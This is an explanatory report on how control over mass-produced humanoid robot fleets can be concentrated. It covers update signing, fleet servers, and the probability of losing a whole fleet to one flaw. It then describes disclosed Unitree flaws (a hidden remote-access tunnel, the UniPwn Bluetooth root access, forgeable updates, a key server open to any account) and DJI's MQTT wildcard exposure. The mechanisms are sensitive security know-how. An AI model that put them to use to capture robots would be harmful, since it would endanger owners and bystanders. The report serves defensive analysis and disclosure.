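# Concentration of control over fleets of mass-produced humanoid robots

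## How a fleet of humanoid robots is commanded

A humanoid robot is a roughly human-shaped mobile machine that can work in places and with tools made for people. It usually has two arms, cameras, and either legs or a wheeled base. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counts a machine as humanoid if it looks human-like and operates autonomously in an environment designed for humans. Legs are optional under that definition, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. In the mid-2000s, such a machine cost a university laboratory about $1 million. An equivalent from a large Chinese manufacturer now costs around $50,000, the Hindustan Times reports, and manufacturers ship tens of thousands a year.

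Robots of the same make run the same software, connect to the same servers and often use the same AI model. Whoever controls one of those shared parts may control every robot that depends on it. That could be the manufacturer, a government with legal power over the manufacturer, or an attacker who has broken into its network. It could also be someone who acts through a legitimate owner by hacking, threatening, bribing or buying that owner, or by obtaining a legal order against them.

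Several parties have a hand in any one robot, and a small example helps to keep them apart. Suppose a logistics company rents 40 humanoids for a warehouse. The maker is the company that designed and built them, and it usually writes their software too. The owner is the person or body with legal control of the robots, which under a rental contract is the maker or a leasing firm. The logistics company is the operator, because it gives the robots their daily tasks. (The maker has owners of its own, its controlling shareholders, and their decisions can reach the robots as well.)

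A fleet is all the robots that take commands or software from the same source, whoever bought them. By this definition, the 40 robots in the warehouse belong to two fleets. They make up the entire fleet that works through the warehouse's task list, and a small part of the fleet of perhaps 10,000 robots that get their software from the maker. The warehouse manager can see the first fleet on a screen but has no view of the second.

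Renting makes the larger fleet matter more. A customer who rents never gains legal control of the robot, and someone else has to keep it running. Agility Robotics, an American maker, planned from early on to charge a monthly fee for its robots. In China, the makers Unitree and AgiBot have also promoted rentals, and Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* predicts that dedicated platforms will emerge to manage and maintain leased robots. Such a platform would be connected to robots on the premises of many unrelated customers.

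### From the manager's screen to the motors

At first, a single engineer with a laptop told one of Agility's Digit robots what to do. The company then upgraded the system so that several robots could work together on one task, and in 2024 it announced Agility Arc, a cloud service that coordinates many robots through a single interface, as Axios reported in *Coming soon*. Arc is a fleet server, a central computer service through which many robots report and receive commands.

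Agility's president, Damion Shelton, described a warehouse with one job from 8 to 11 a.m. and a trailer full of stock arriving at 3 p.m. The manager wants every robot charged by the time the trailer arrives. She enters both jobs into the system. The server has each robot's charge level and record of successes and failures, so it can assign some robots to the morning job while others charge, then send them all to the trailer. The manager chooses the jobs and their times, but the server probably decides which robot goes where.

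One robot receives a short message with an order to take a bin from the trailer and put it on the conveyor. *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), a survey of humanoid security drawn from 89 studies, divides a humanoid into seven layers. The order passes through five of them on its way to the motors.

- The application layer holds the software for the particular job, here moving bins.
- The decision-making layer turns the job into a plan: walk to the trailer, face the bin, grip, lift, turn, walk, set down. In many newer robots a robot control model, a trained AI model that turns camera images and instructions into movements, does much of this.
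- Middleware carries messages between the robot's programs. Many humanoids use a version of ROS, the Robot Operating System, for the purpose.
- The data-processing layer runs the control loops. A control loop is a short program that compares the measured position of a joint with the intended one, corrects the motor, and repeats this many times a second.
- The physical layer is the motors, joints and frame.

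The sixth layer, sensing and perception, feeds information the other way, from cameras and joint sensors up to the planning software. The last layer is the social interface, through which people near the robot speak or gesture to it.

The motor controller in a robot's knee receives an order as a number, a target angle or a force, that doesn't identify who gave the order. The controller cannot distinguish a manager's command from an intruder's, so authority has to be checked earlier. Surve and colleagues recommend that every boundary between layers restrict which programs may send messages and what they may send, check that the values are within safe bounds, and record all of it for later audit. They also recommend hard limits at the control level, so that a joint cannot move at a dangerous speed even when the software above it requests one. These limits protect bystanders from violent movements,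 but they would do little to stop a captured robot from walking at a safe speed to the wrong place.

### Who else can change the robot's behaviour

How the robots carry out the manager's order depends on software that she did not write. New versions reach robots already in use through the update channel, normally an internet connection to the maker. To keep strangers from sending software the same way, a maker can sign its updates. The maker's computer uses the update file and a long secret number, called the signing key, to compute a signature, which it attaches to the file. Each robot stores a matching public number, which it can use to verify signatures but not to produce them. If anyone has changed even one character of the file, or signed it with a different key, the check fails and the robot does not install the update.

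Signing software updates protects the fleet against everyone except the holder of the signing key. An employee who copies the key, or a thief who steals it, can produce software that every robot of that make will install as genuine. A government that can compel the maker to sign software can do the same without holding the key. The software still has to reach the robots, so an outsider also needs access to the update channel or a way to imitate it. An attacker with both the signed software and the channel can replace the program that carries out the manager's orders, possibly without any change appearing on her screen. If the maker does not use signatures, access to the channel is enough.

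The supplier of the robot control model has a second route. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the supplier can change the robot's behaviour without sending anything to the robot. If the model runs on the onboard computer, changes to it travel through the update channel like any other software. Sometimes the supplier is the robot's maker, and the Chinese companies AgiBot and Galbot are each developing their own model. The supplier can also be a different company. The Hindustan Times describes how Astra, an OpenAI language model not designed for the physical world, taught itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge after someone connected it to a robotic arm. Surve and colleagues note that researchers have already demonstrated supply-chain attacks, which tamper with a product before the customer receives it, on models that let robots see and handle objects.

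A person can also steer a robot remotely through the parts of a job its software cannot yet manage, and the robot's maker keeps the recording as training data. AgiBot runs a 3,000-square-metre site in Shanghai where people steer robots through everyday tasks to produce such data. The Hindustan Times reports that some companies employ workers in low-wage countries to oversee small groups of delivery vehicles. A rogue driver is a limited danger because one person can steer only one robot or a few at a time. The remote-driving software poses a wider risk because it may be present on every robot of the same make, and whoever administers it decides who can drive them.

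People near a robot can also interfere with it. Surve and colleagues point out that humanoids work in hospitals, factories and public venues where anybody can walk up to them, and that researchers have hidden commands in sound that humans cannot hear. But an attacker with a loudspeaker can reach only the robots within earshot. Control of a fleet depends mainly on access to the server, the key and the model.

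### One part that hands over the whole fleet

Engineers call a part a single point of failure if losing it would disable the whole system or capturing it would give someone control of it. The maker's signing key is a single point of failure for all the robots that trust it, and a fleet server is one for the robots that take their tasks from it. A charging station usually is not, since the robots can go to another. A shared flaw is an unintentional weakness in every robot with the same design or code. It has much the same effect as a single point of failure, because a method of breaking into one of these robots works on all of them.

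The difference this makes follows from simple probability. Suppose that each robot in a fleet of 10,000 has a 1% chance of capture in a given year. The 1% is an assumption for the arithmetic. Surve and colleagues scored the defences of three real robots at between 39.9% and 79.5% of their scale, but those scores measure how mature the defences are, not the chance of capture. In 2025, they knew of no major public cyberattack on a humanoid.

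If the captures are independent, so that an attacker has to find a separate way into each machine, the owner loses an average of 10,000 × 0.01 = 100 robots a year. The standard deviation is the square root of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 10, so the owner loses between 70 and 130 robots in nearly every year. A loss of 1,000 is about 90 standard deviations above the average, and its probability is below one in 10⁶²⁷.

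Now suppose that all 10,000 robots share one flaw, and that each year there is a 1% chance of somebody finding and using it, in which case the owner loses the whole fleet. The expected loss is still 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 robots a year, so an owner who looks only at averages would see no difference between the two fleets.

If two makers each supply 5,000 robots, and each maker's robots have their own flaw and an independent 1% chance of capture, the chance that at least one half of the fleet is captured is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. The chance that both halves are captured is 0.01², or 0.01%. The same method works for ten makers with 1,000 robots each.

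| Arrangement of the 10,000 robots | Chance of losing at least 1,000 | Chance of losing at least 5,000 | Chance of losing all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each robot independent | practically zero | practically zero | practically zero |
| One flaw shared by all | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Two independent makers | 1.99% | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Ten independent makers | 9.56% | about 1 in 41 million | 1 in 10²⁰ |

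The expected loss is 100 robots in every row, but diversity makes smaller losses more frequent and total loss very rare. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harm grows with the number of robots captured. A hundred captured robots scattered over a continent would mostly be expensive to repair, while 10,000 acting at the same moment could do a far more serious kind of harm. If harm rises with the square of the number captured, the expected harm from a fleet with one shared flaw is about 99 times that from a fully independent fleet, and splitting the fleet between two makers cuts it roughly in half. But if 5,000 robots are enough for an attacker's purpose, the split nearly doubles the chance of disaster, from 1% to 1.99%.

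These figures depend heavily on two assumptions. One is that each key has a 1% chance of being stolen, whatever the size of the maker. A large maker can afford to guard one key very well, and two smaller makers might each guard theirs less well. If each of their keys had a 2% chance of being stolen, the chance of losing at least half the fleet would be 3.96% and the expected loss would double to 200 robots. But a key that controls 10,000 robots is worth more to a thief than one that controls 5,000, so it should attract more determined thieves. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

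The other assumption is that the two makers are independent. Suppose they license the same robot control model, and half of each maker's 1% risk comes from that model. The chance of losing all 10,000 robots is then about 0.5%, fifty times the 0.01% in the table. The makers have to be independent at every point from which someone can command the robots, and a buyer who sees only the outside of the machines will struggle to check this.

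### How many robots there are, and what they do

A fleet of 10,000 is a realistic size. AgiBot had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, though production figures do not show how many still run and take updates.

The industry's total shipments for 2025 are still uncertain. Omdia now estimates about 15,000 worldwide, according to *Omdia预计2025年全球人形机器人出货约1.5万台，2031年超112万台* (2026), a short item on the Chinese financial site 金融界 that is labelled as AI-generated from third-party data. Omdia's January estimate was about 13,000 (TechNode, 2026). Counterpoint Research estimates that 16,000 were installed, and IDC estimates that about 18,000 were shipped, according to Jiemian's *IDC sees global humanoid robot shipments at about 18,000 units in 2025*. The International Federation of Robotics counted only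 about 7,000 sold, but it excludes consumer and military humanoids. A fair middle figure is therefore 15,000, with an error of a few thousand either way.

Counterpoint's count is the most useful for 2026 because it runs furthest into the year. It puts shipments at more than 16,000 robots in the third quarter and more than 38,000 since January, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). Most came from China, and the United States has banned imports of new foreign-made humanoids since July. Estimates for the first half of the year vary widely. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100, Counterpoint counted more than 22,000, and a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000 for Chinese vendors alone, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). IDC counted nearly 25,000, according to Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump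 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026). The highest figure is more than 50% above the lowest, but all of them show the industry growing severalfold in a year.

Announced targets are much less reliable than any of these. AgiBot expected to ship between 40,000 and 50,000 robots in 2026, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). According to Counterpoint, it shipped 9,700 in the first half and accounted for 28.8% of industry shipments in the third quarter, or a little over 14,000 robots in nine months. To reach even the lower end of its target, the company would need to ship more than 25,000 in the last quarter, well above the entire industry's shipments in the third.

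Orders are firmer than targets but less certain than shipments, and how firm they are depends on the wording of the contract. In November 2026 GXO, an American logistics company, announced a plan for up to 1,000 Apollo robots from the maker Apptronik over four years. According to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026), trials begin in 2027, and the companies "intend to progress" towards the larger number only after the robots meet agreed standards for productivity and safety. Because this is a statement of intent, GXO could end up with far fewer than 1,000. Agility claims more than $300 million in multi-year orders, but Abdullahi (2026) found in *Agility's New Digit 5 Robot Has $300M in Orders* that, according to securities filings, one customer agreement accounts for most of that sum. Early access to the robot starts only in 2027.

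Most humanoids at work today perform, collect data or serve as research equipment. Counterpoint Research (2026) estimates that those uses made up more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026, while service and guide work made up about 19%, manufacturing 13%, and warehousing and logistics 5%. Smart Analytics Global says over 70% of shipments in the same period went to "industrial and commercial applications", according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). The two estimates may conflict less than they appear to, since a robot rented out to dance at shopping centres is arguably in commercial use. Counterpoint's finer categories better show what the robots physically do, and they fit the federation's remark that many of the humanoids sold in 2025 were not doing productive work. Carmakers, among the keenest early customers, were piloting a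 handful of robots per plant, or a few dozen at most.

The mix is shifting, with growth in the third quarter coming mainly from theme parks, shops and reception desks. The Chimelong parks in southern China expect to have about 1,000 AgiBot robots by the end of the year, and Galbot's robots have moved from trials to daily use in pharmacies run with the delivery company Meituan. Factories and warehouses are still mostly testing whether the robots can do the job, and Counterpoint expects clearer growth there in the first half of 2027.

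## Security flaws shared by every Unitree robot of a model

Unitree, a Chinese maker of robot dogs and humanoids, sells its robots cheaply enough for a security researcher to buy one and take it apart. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, says this is the main reason researchers concentrate on Unitree, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025). The flaws they have found are much better evidence of how one flaw ends up in a whole fleet, and of how a maker responds when told about it, than of how Unitree compares with its competitors. They are weak evidence that Unitree's robots are less secure, because other makers' humanoids have had less scrutiny.

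### Remote control built into the Go1

Unitree released the Go1, a robot dog, in 2021 at prices from $2,500 to $8,500, and has since discontinued it. Every Go1 came with a program that ran at startup and, if the robot was online, opened a tunnel to CloudSail, a Chinese remote-access service. A tunnel lets someone outside a building's network reach a device inside it, bypassing the protections that normally block incoming traffic.

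Two researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, found the program and recovered a key to the service. The key let them list the connected dogs, watch through their cameras and log in to them, since Unitree had given all of them the same default password. They counted 1,919 Go1s that had connected at some point, according to CyberInsider's *Remote Access Backdoor Discovered in Chinese Robot Dog Unitree Go1*. Most connected from Chinese addresses, and some from universities such as MIT and Princeton. The key could have reached these robots over the years, but the researchers took control only of each other's dogs, according to Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025), and nobody has shown that anyone captured the others.

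Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!), a group that assigns entries in the public CVE catalogue of security flaws, classed the tunnel service as hidden functionality. According to its *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), the robot's documentation did not mention the tunnel and owners had no chance to refuse it. Unitree rejected the word "backdoor". In a statement in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, it argued that the service was meant to let customers drive their robots remotely, that the terms of use on a website described the risks, and that any user who logged in could see the files. It blamed the exposure on hackers who had stolen a key that another company issued and stored.

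The point about visible files is weak, because an owner would have had to know what to look for. But the evidence doesn't establish bad intent, and Makris himself told Axios that he could not rule out "sloppy programming". Either way, whoever held the key could reach any Go1 that was online, from anywhere in the world.

A researcher warned Unitree about the service in December 2023. The company withdrew the key only in March 2025, within two days of the full report, and says it closed the service on 29 March. Unitree could still issue a new key, so AHA! advises owners to remove the program from the robot.

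### A Bluetooth flaw in the dogs and the humanoids

In its statement on the Go1, Unitree said that its later models had never used the tunnel. In September 2025, Makris, Finisterre and Konstantin Severov published a different flaw, which they named UniPwn, in those later models. It gave an attacker root access, meaning unrestricted control of the robot's computer, on the Go2 and B2 dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids.

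A new owner connects the robot to Wi-Fi by using a phone to send it the network's name and password over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link. Unitree encrypted these messages with the same secret key in every robot, so anyone who extracted the key from one robot had it for all of them. Makris had already published the key in July. Apart from the key, the robot checked a sender's identity only by a fixed word, which was also the same in every robot. The robot then passed the text it had received to a program with root access without checking that it was only a network name and a password, so an attacker could hide commands in the text.

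The researchers demonstrated root access and published a harmless example that restarts the robot. They also described the flaw as "wormable", meaning that a captured robot could search for other Unitree robots nearby and capture them too. They inferred this from how the flaw works and reported no such chain of infections. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) calls the flaw "extremely viral", but the American cybersecurity agency CISA was more cautious. CISA rated the technical impact as total but judged that attackers could not automate the attack, according to the flaw's record in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). It gave no reason for this judgment, but it may have been that an attacker must bring a radio close to a robot.

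Bluetooth typically reaches tens of metres at most indoors, which limits the spread but does not prevent it. Suppose an infected robot infects an average of R others before someone removes the infection. If R is below 1, a single infection leads to about 1/(1 − R) infected robots in total, which is 2 robots when R is 0.5 and 10 when R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the infection can keep spreading until no uninfected robots are within range. A G1 alone in a laboratory has an R of nearly zero. In a warehouse with 40 of them, R might be well above 1, in which case one infection could spread to all 40.

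An outbreak would therefore tend to stay in one building, unless the robots travel. If a fleet of 10,000 robots works in groups of 40, an attacker would have to start 250 separate outbreaks to capture them all. Someone with a key that gives access over the internet, like the Go1's, could capture the whole fleet remotely.

A rental company, though, moves its robots from one event to the next and stores them side by side in between. AHA! describes a hypothetical attacker who captures a robot at a hostage scene or a bomb disposal, then walks it towards others of the same make. Makris was worried about the police in Nottinghamshire, England, who were testing a Go2 and, he said, ignored his attempts to warn them.

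Unitree responded slowly to the report. The researchers contacted the company on 14 May 2025, and in July it indicated that a repair might take years, then stopped answering. On 29 September, nine days after publication, it announced it had completed most of the fixes and would soon send them out. AHA! confirmed on 7 October that recent updates did not repair the flaw. The GCVE record lists G1 software up to version 1.4.4 as affected. Unitree had probably fixed the flaw by 2026, since a G1 studied that year protected its Bluetooth link differently, but the record doesn't list a fixed version.

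Mayoral-Vilches advised owners to turn off Bluetooth and keep their robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network. This reduces the danger, but a robot without internet access cannot download the fix. Owners may also have to break into the robot to turn off Bluetooth. "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real," he told IEEE Spectrum.

### What a G1 sends to its maker's servers

Alias Robotics had meanwhile examined the G1 more broadly. For *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) took one apart, copied its files, worked out how its programs and encryption functioned, and watched its network traffic. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) give the measurements in a shorter account, *Cybersecurity AI*. On 9 September 2025, they recorded ten minutes of outgoing data inside the robot, at the point just before encryption.

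Within five seconds of starting up, the G1 connected to two outside servers. Every 300 seconds it sent a report of about 4.6 kilobytes listing its battery state, the temperature and torque of each joint, the angle of its body, its memory use and the programs it was running. It did not notify its owner of the connections or the reports.

The longer report's summary lists audio and images among the data sent out, but the shorter report says the researchers could not confirm this. They saw the microphones and camera streaming within the robot's local network, where anyone listening could receive the streams, and they found software capable of sending video to a cloud service.

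Their traffic figures do not settle the question. A report of 4.6 kilobytes every five minutes averages about 0.12 kilobits per second, but the researchers measured about 1,030 kilobits per second on the main connection, more than 8,000 times as much. The larger figure could be a brief peak, or the recording could have missed some traffic. The paper does not explain the gap, which matters because a steady flow at the higher rate would be enough for compressed video.

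The location of the servers is also in dispute. The researchers describe them as "Chinese infrastructure". According to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025), Unitree says that its robots are offline until the user connects them, and that they then send only basic data, such as serial numbers and health status, to servers in Singapore or the customer's region. Both sides agree that a connected robot reports on its own condition. The surveillance claim is much less certain, and it comes from Alias Robotics, which has a commercial interest because both papers conclude that humanoids need AI security tools of the kind it develops. The shorter paper is also inconsistent about the G1's defences. It calls them the most mature the researchers have seen in commercial robotics and says the robot has no built-in secrets, but one of its main findings is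 a built-in encryption key that was identical in several G1s.

The G1's connections to Unitree's servers matter more for control of a fleet than the battery readings it sends. One of the two connections belonged to the robot's update program, so the G1 uses the same servers to report its condition and to coordinate its updates. The researchers installed an AI agent on the robot and had it look for ways into Unitree's servers. The servers refused an anonymous login. The agent prepared further logins with the robot's own credentials, but the researchers did not try them, for ethical reasons. Nobody has publicly shown that an attacker can use one captured G1 to break into the servers that all G1s connect to.

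### Updates that anyone could forge

In February 2026 Makris published a flaw in Unitree's update files. Unitree encrypted its updates with a method that uses the same secret to lock and unlock them, instead of signing them with a key that never leaves the company. Every robot therefore had to contain the secret, and Makris extracted it. A robot cannot distinguish Unitree's updates from those a stranger makes with the same secret, according to AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), and the flaw appears to affect all of Unitree's current models. Unitree had used different secrets for different generations of robot, but this made no difference because anyone could read both in the software.

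AHA! knew of no public method for inserting a forged update into the update channel without the owner's knowledge, so an attacker would need special access to the machine. But anyone who broke into the channel could replace the software of any Unitree robot that fetched its updates there. AHA! suggested that Unitree switch to signed updates. AHA! did not warn the company before publishing, citing Unitree's past hostility to reports of security flaws.

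### A different key for each robot, and one server that gave them out

Olivier Laflamme, a security researcher, spent about three months on the G1 and in August 2026 published two more ways to gain root access to the EDU version, which Unitree sells for research and teaching. Both work on software versions up to 1.5.2.

An attacker must be on the same local network as the robot to exploit CVE-2026-76639. The G1's built-in chatbot accepted uploaded files without properly checking where it stored them, so an attacker could plant a file among programs the robot trusts. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), the robot also kept a fixed encryption key where any of its programs could read it.

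CVE-2026-76640 starts over Bluetooth and is more revealing about fleets. This time an attacker needed Unitree's servers to decrypt the key to the robot's Bluetooth link, which was not simply a value copied into every unit. A nearby device could request an encrypted copy of the key from the robot, but only the servers could decrypt it. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) explains that they did so for anyone with a free Unitree account, without checking whether that person owned the robot. Laflamme used the key and some ordinary programming errors in the Bluetooth software to gain control of the robot. He warned that an attacker could then replace the AI models on board or switch off collision detection on a machine that weighs about 90 pounds.

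Laflamme also used one captured G1 to attack another in the same room. This test is firmer evidence than the claim about UniPwn, but it does not show whether an infection would keep spreading through a building full of robots.

Unitree responded better than it had a year earlier. Between 1 July and 6 August it changed its servers to check ownership before releasing a key, and it paid Laflamme $5,000. He called the cooperation close to ideal. Because the fix was on the servers, it protected the whole fleet without owners having to install anything, and it should also stop a captured robot from obtaining its neighbour's key. Someone who had already collected a robot's key could presumably still use it unless Unitree also replaced the keys. The errors in the robot's own software take longer to fix. At the end of August, The Hacker News could not confirm a fixed version for either flaw (*Two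 Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026).

### No known outbreak outside a test

No public report describes anyone using these flaws to capture a group of robots outside a test. CISA recorded only a proof of concept for UniPwn, and OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-2894* (2025) shows the same for the Go1 service. CraftedSignal's *Unitree G1 EDU Firmware BLE Authentication Bypass and RCE* (2026) marks the newer Bluetooth flaw as absent from CISA's list of flaws that attackers have used. Unitree's statement on the Go1 refers to hackers who took control of users' machines, but it may mean the researchers.

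This is only partly reassuring, because few owners would notice if their robot were captured. It can go on working normally, and Makris pointed out that an intruder could hide in its start-up routine and block new software without the user knowing. In late October 2026, the GCVE record listed a 2.7% chance that attackers would use UniPwn within 30 days, based on a statistical forecast called EPSS. Such forecasts rely heavily on attacks seen on the internet, and a Bluetooth attack in a warehouse would not show up there.

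### Scoring the defences of a whole robot

A list of flaws covers only what researchers looked for and found. Surve and colleagues tried to measure defences more evenly. They narrowed 530 studies down to 89, from which they drew 39 kinds of attack and 35 kinds of defence. They set the attacks against the defences in a grid, weighted the result by risk, and applied it to the G1 EDU, Agility's Digit and SoftBank's Pepper, an older social robot. The three robots scored between 39.9% and 79.5%.

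The score is weighted by risk, so a robot gains more credit for resisting a serious attack than a trivial one. For example, if there were only two attacks and one was three times as serious as the other, a robot that stopped only the lesser attack would score 25%, rather than the 50% it would get if both counted equally. The weights are judgements, so the researchers also ran a Monte Carlo analysis, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly varied inputs to see how much the result changes. A stable result shows that the score does not depend on one exact choice of numbers, but not that the list of attacks is complete or that a listed defence works on the actual robot.

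Mayoral-Vilches objects for this reason, arguing that the field is too young for such a system because the 89 studies mostly concern isolated weaknesses, such as blinding a camera, and hands-on work uncovers faults that no model would have predicted. The Unitree cases support him. A robot might earn credit for encrypting its Bluetooth messages even though every unit uses the same key, which someone would have to open one up to discover.

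Another limit of the scores for assessing fleet control is that they rate one robot at a time. The survey's list of attacks does include poisoned updates that reach many robots at once, but two robots with the same score could still differ greatly in how many other robots the same attack would compromise. A buyer of a thousand robots needs to know that as well.

### How far different keys and different makers help

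The obvious remedy for a shared secret is to give every robot its own. The table applies this to the flaws above.

| Flaw | What the robots had in common | Would a separate secret in each robot have helped? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Go1 service | Key to the remote-access service, default password | Partly: it would have blocked the logins, but the service key still opened the cameras |
| UniPwn | Bluetooth key, fixed word, faulty code | Yes, against spread, as long as nobody could collect the keys |
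| Forged updates | Secret values in the update software | Yes, though signatures do the same job more simply |
| G1 over Bluetooth, 2026 | Server that released the keys, faulty code | No: the server gave out the key to any robot in range |

Separate keys protect robots well when an attacker has to extract each key from a different machine, but much less when one service can supply them all. Laflamme's attack still required someone near the robot, but it no longer required a secret that was hard to obtain. The makers could avoid this weakness by having the robot and the owner's phone agree on a key during setup, so that no server ever holds it. Owners who lost their phones would then need another way to regain access, probably a physical button on the robot, and the maker could not help them remotely.

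A separate key for each robot also doesn't fix faulty code. If every G1 mishandles the same kind of message, the key only limits who can send it.

How much a fleet gains from running different software depends on how different the software is. According to the GCVE record, all Unitree models run software derived from one codebase, MIT Cheetah. The code has two main branches, one for the G1 humanoid and one for the Go2 dog, and UniPwn worked on both. A police force that bought Unitree dogs and humanoids would therefore have the same flaw in both.

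Makers that started from the same code may share its flaws, but a flaw in one maker's robots did not necessarily come from that code. AHA! traces UniPwn to a script in a folder of Unitree's own modules, which suggests that Unitree added the fault. If so, another company that started from the MIT code would not have it. Makers with no shared history can also have the same flaw if they depend on the same component. Surve and colleagues cite a weakness in the security standard for DDS, the messaging system many ROS robots use, that lets an attacker replay old messages even with the protection turned on. Robots from several makers could have that weakness.

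If the makers' software is independent, mixing makes also slows an infection that passes between neighbouring robots. Suppose an infected robot would infect 1.6 others in a building full of its own make, enough for the outbreak to spread through the building. If half the robots nearby come from another maker, it infects only about 0.8, and the outbreak dies out after about five robots on average. This works only if the two makes stand side by side. Putting one make in each warehouse limits the damage to half of a company's sites but doesn't slow the spread within them.

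A drawback of buying robots from two makers is that somebody has to keep both kinds patched. Mayoral-Vilches writes that robot makers take several years on average to fix known flaws, and a customer with two makers has to wait for both.

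## How one server gave a stranger access to 7,000 DJI robots

The Unitree flaws were inside the robots, so an attacker usually had to extract a secret from one robot or get close to another. Sammy Azdoufal, a French programmer living in Barcelona, didn't have to do either. He had bought the Chinese drone maker DJI's Romo, a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera and a microphone, and wanted to steer it with a PlayStation controller. In February 2026 he showed that DJI's server accepted his own robot's login and then sent him data from thousands of other robots.

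A vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a humanoid. But both depend on a fleet server in the same way, and a humanoid maker could easily make the same mistake.

### One login for every robot

DJI's phone app can already drive the Romo, so Azdoufal only had to learn what the app sent. He worked this out with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, and extracted his robot's token, a string of characters that proves to the server that a request comes from the robot's owner. According to RTÉ's *French programmer says accidentally hacked 7,000 robot vacuums*, he noticed the other robots while looking for his robot's battery level, because he wanted the robot to make a crying sound when its battery ran low.

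The robots and phones communicated through MQTT, a messaging system common in connected devices. Each robot sends its messages to a central program called the broker and labels each message with a topic, such as "robot 4471, battery". A phone subscribes to the topics of its owner's robot, and the broker forwards those messages to the phone.

The broker has to check whether a login is genuine and whether that customer may use a given topic. DJI's broker made only the first check (DroneXL, 2026). MQTT also has a wildcard, a single character that stands for every topic, so any customer with a valid login could ask for all the messages from all the robots.

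Reading a topic and sending commands to it are separate permissions, and a broker can restrict one correctly but not the other. Judging how much control Azdoufal had therefore requires considering both.

### What he could see and what he could move

The Verge broke the story, and Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* reprints its report. On 10 February, Azdoufal gave The Verge's reporter a live demonstration. Robots appeared one after another on a world map, sending data on their serial numbers, the rooms they were cleaning and the obstacles they had met. After nine minutes, his laptop had listed 6,700 devices in 24 countries. The reporter gave him the serial number of a Romo that a colleague had been reviewing. Azdoufal could see that it was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left, and within minutes he had an accurate floor plan of the colleague's home.

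There is less evidence that he could move other people's robots. He says he drove a robot remotely and watched through its camera in a test with a friend. DJI had restricted such access by the day of the demonstration, and he could not drive the colleague's robot, see through its camera or listen through its microphone. He did show live video from his own Romo without entering its security PIN. DJI later admitted that strangers could in theory have watched live video, but did not mention movement. Headlines such as Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* therefore go beyond what he demonstrated. He could certainly read data from thousands of robots. He could probably have driven many of them a few days earlier, but no independent witness saw him drive a stranger's robot.

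Press totals differ mostly because they count different things. News outlets rounded 6,700 up to 7,000. TechSpot explains that the figure of more than 10,000 includes DJI's portable power stations, large batteries that used the same server. A widely shared post then described all 10,000 as robots.

The count of 6,700 includes only robots that sent something during the nine minutes. A robot that reports every three seconds, as The Verge described, would send 180 messages in that time, so 6,700 robots would send about 1.2 million. Azdoufal collected just over 100,000, or about 15 per robot. Either most of the robots first appeared late in the scan or many of them reported less often. If most appeared late, a longer scan would have found more robots.

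### DJI's account of the repair

DJI says its own staff found the flaw during a routine review in late January, before two outside researchers reported it. Its first patch, released on 8 February, did not reach all of its servers, and a second on 10 February fixed the rest. As with Unitree's server repair, owners did not have to install anything.

On 10 February, before the second patch had taken full effect, a DJI spokesperson told The Verge that the company had resolved the issue the week before. About half an hour later, the reporter watched thousands of robots appear on Azdoufal's screen. By the next morning, Azdoufal could no longer reach any robot, including his own. If the statement was an honest mistake, DJI did not know which of its own servers were still open. Azdoufal doubts that the company found the flaw by itself, and nobody outside DJI can check.

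Outsiders also cannot check whether anyone else used the flaw. DJI told The Verge that nearly all the activity came from researchers testing their own devices, "with only a handful of potential exceptions". In its public account, *Security and Continuous Improvement*, DJI attributes the activity mainly to researchers' testing and says it found no evidence of misuse, but does not mention the exceptions. According to DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026), DJI promised Azdoufal $30,000 for one of his findings. At least one of the other flaws he had reported was still unfixed on 17 February.

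The Romo had passed several security assessments before the problem became public. DJI's *Your Home, Your Data, Your Control* lists three product certificates from 2025, one of which covers default passwords and the security of updates. It also lists a 2026 test by the German inspection company TÜV SÜD, which found no problems above low severity. DJI says this test covered the robot and the phone app, but does not mention the servers. A company buying humanoids should ask whether the testers tried to access one customer's robot with another customer's login.

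### Why encryption did not help

The Verge reported that Azdoufal could read everything in plain text. DJI replied that messages between the robots and its servers had always been encrypted with TLS, the standard protection for internet traffic. Both statements can be true. TLS protects a message from eavesdroppers on its way to the server, which decrypts it, looks up who should receive it, and encrypts it again for that recipient. DJI's server treated Azdoufal as a legitimate recipient, so it encrypted other people's data for him and sent it.

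The location of the servers made little difference either. Azdoufal could log in to DJI's American, European and Chinese servers from Barcelona. Kevin Finisterre, one of the researchers behind the Unitree findings, told The Verge that storing the data on a server in the United States does not stop DJI's employees in China from reading it.

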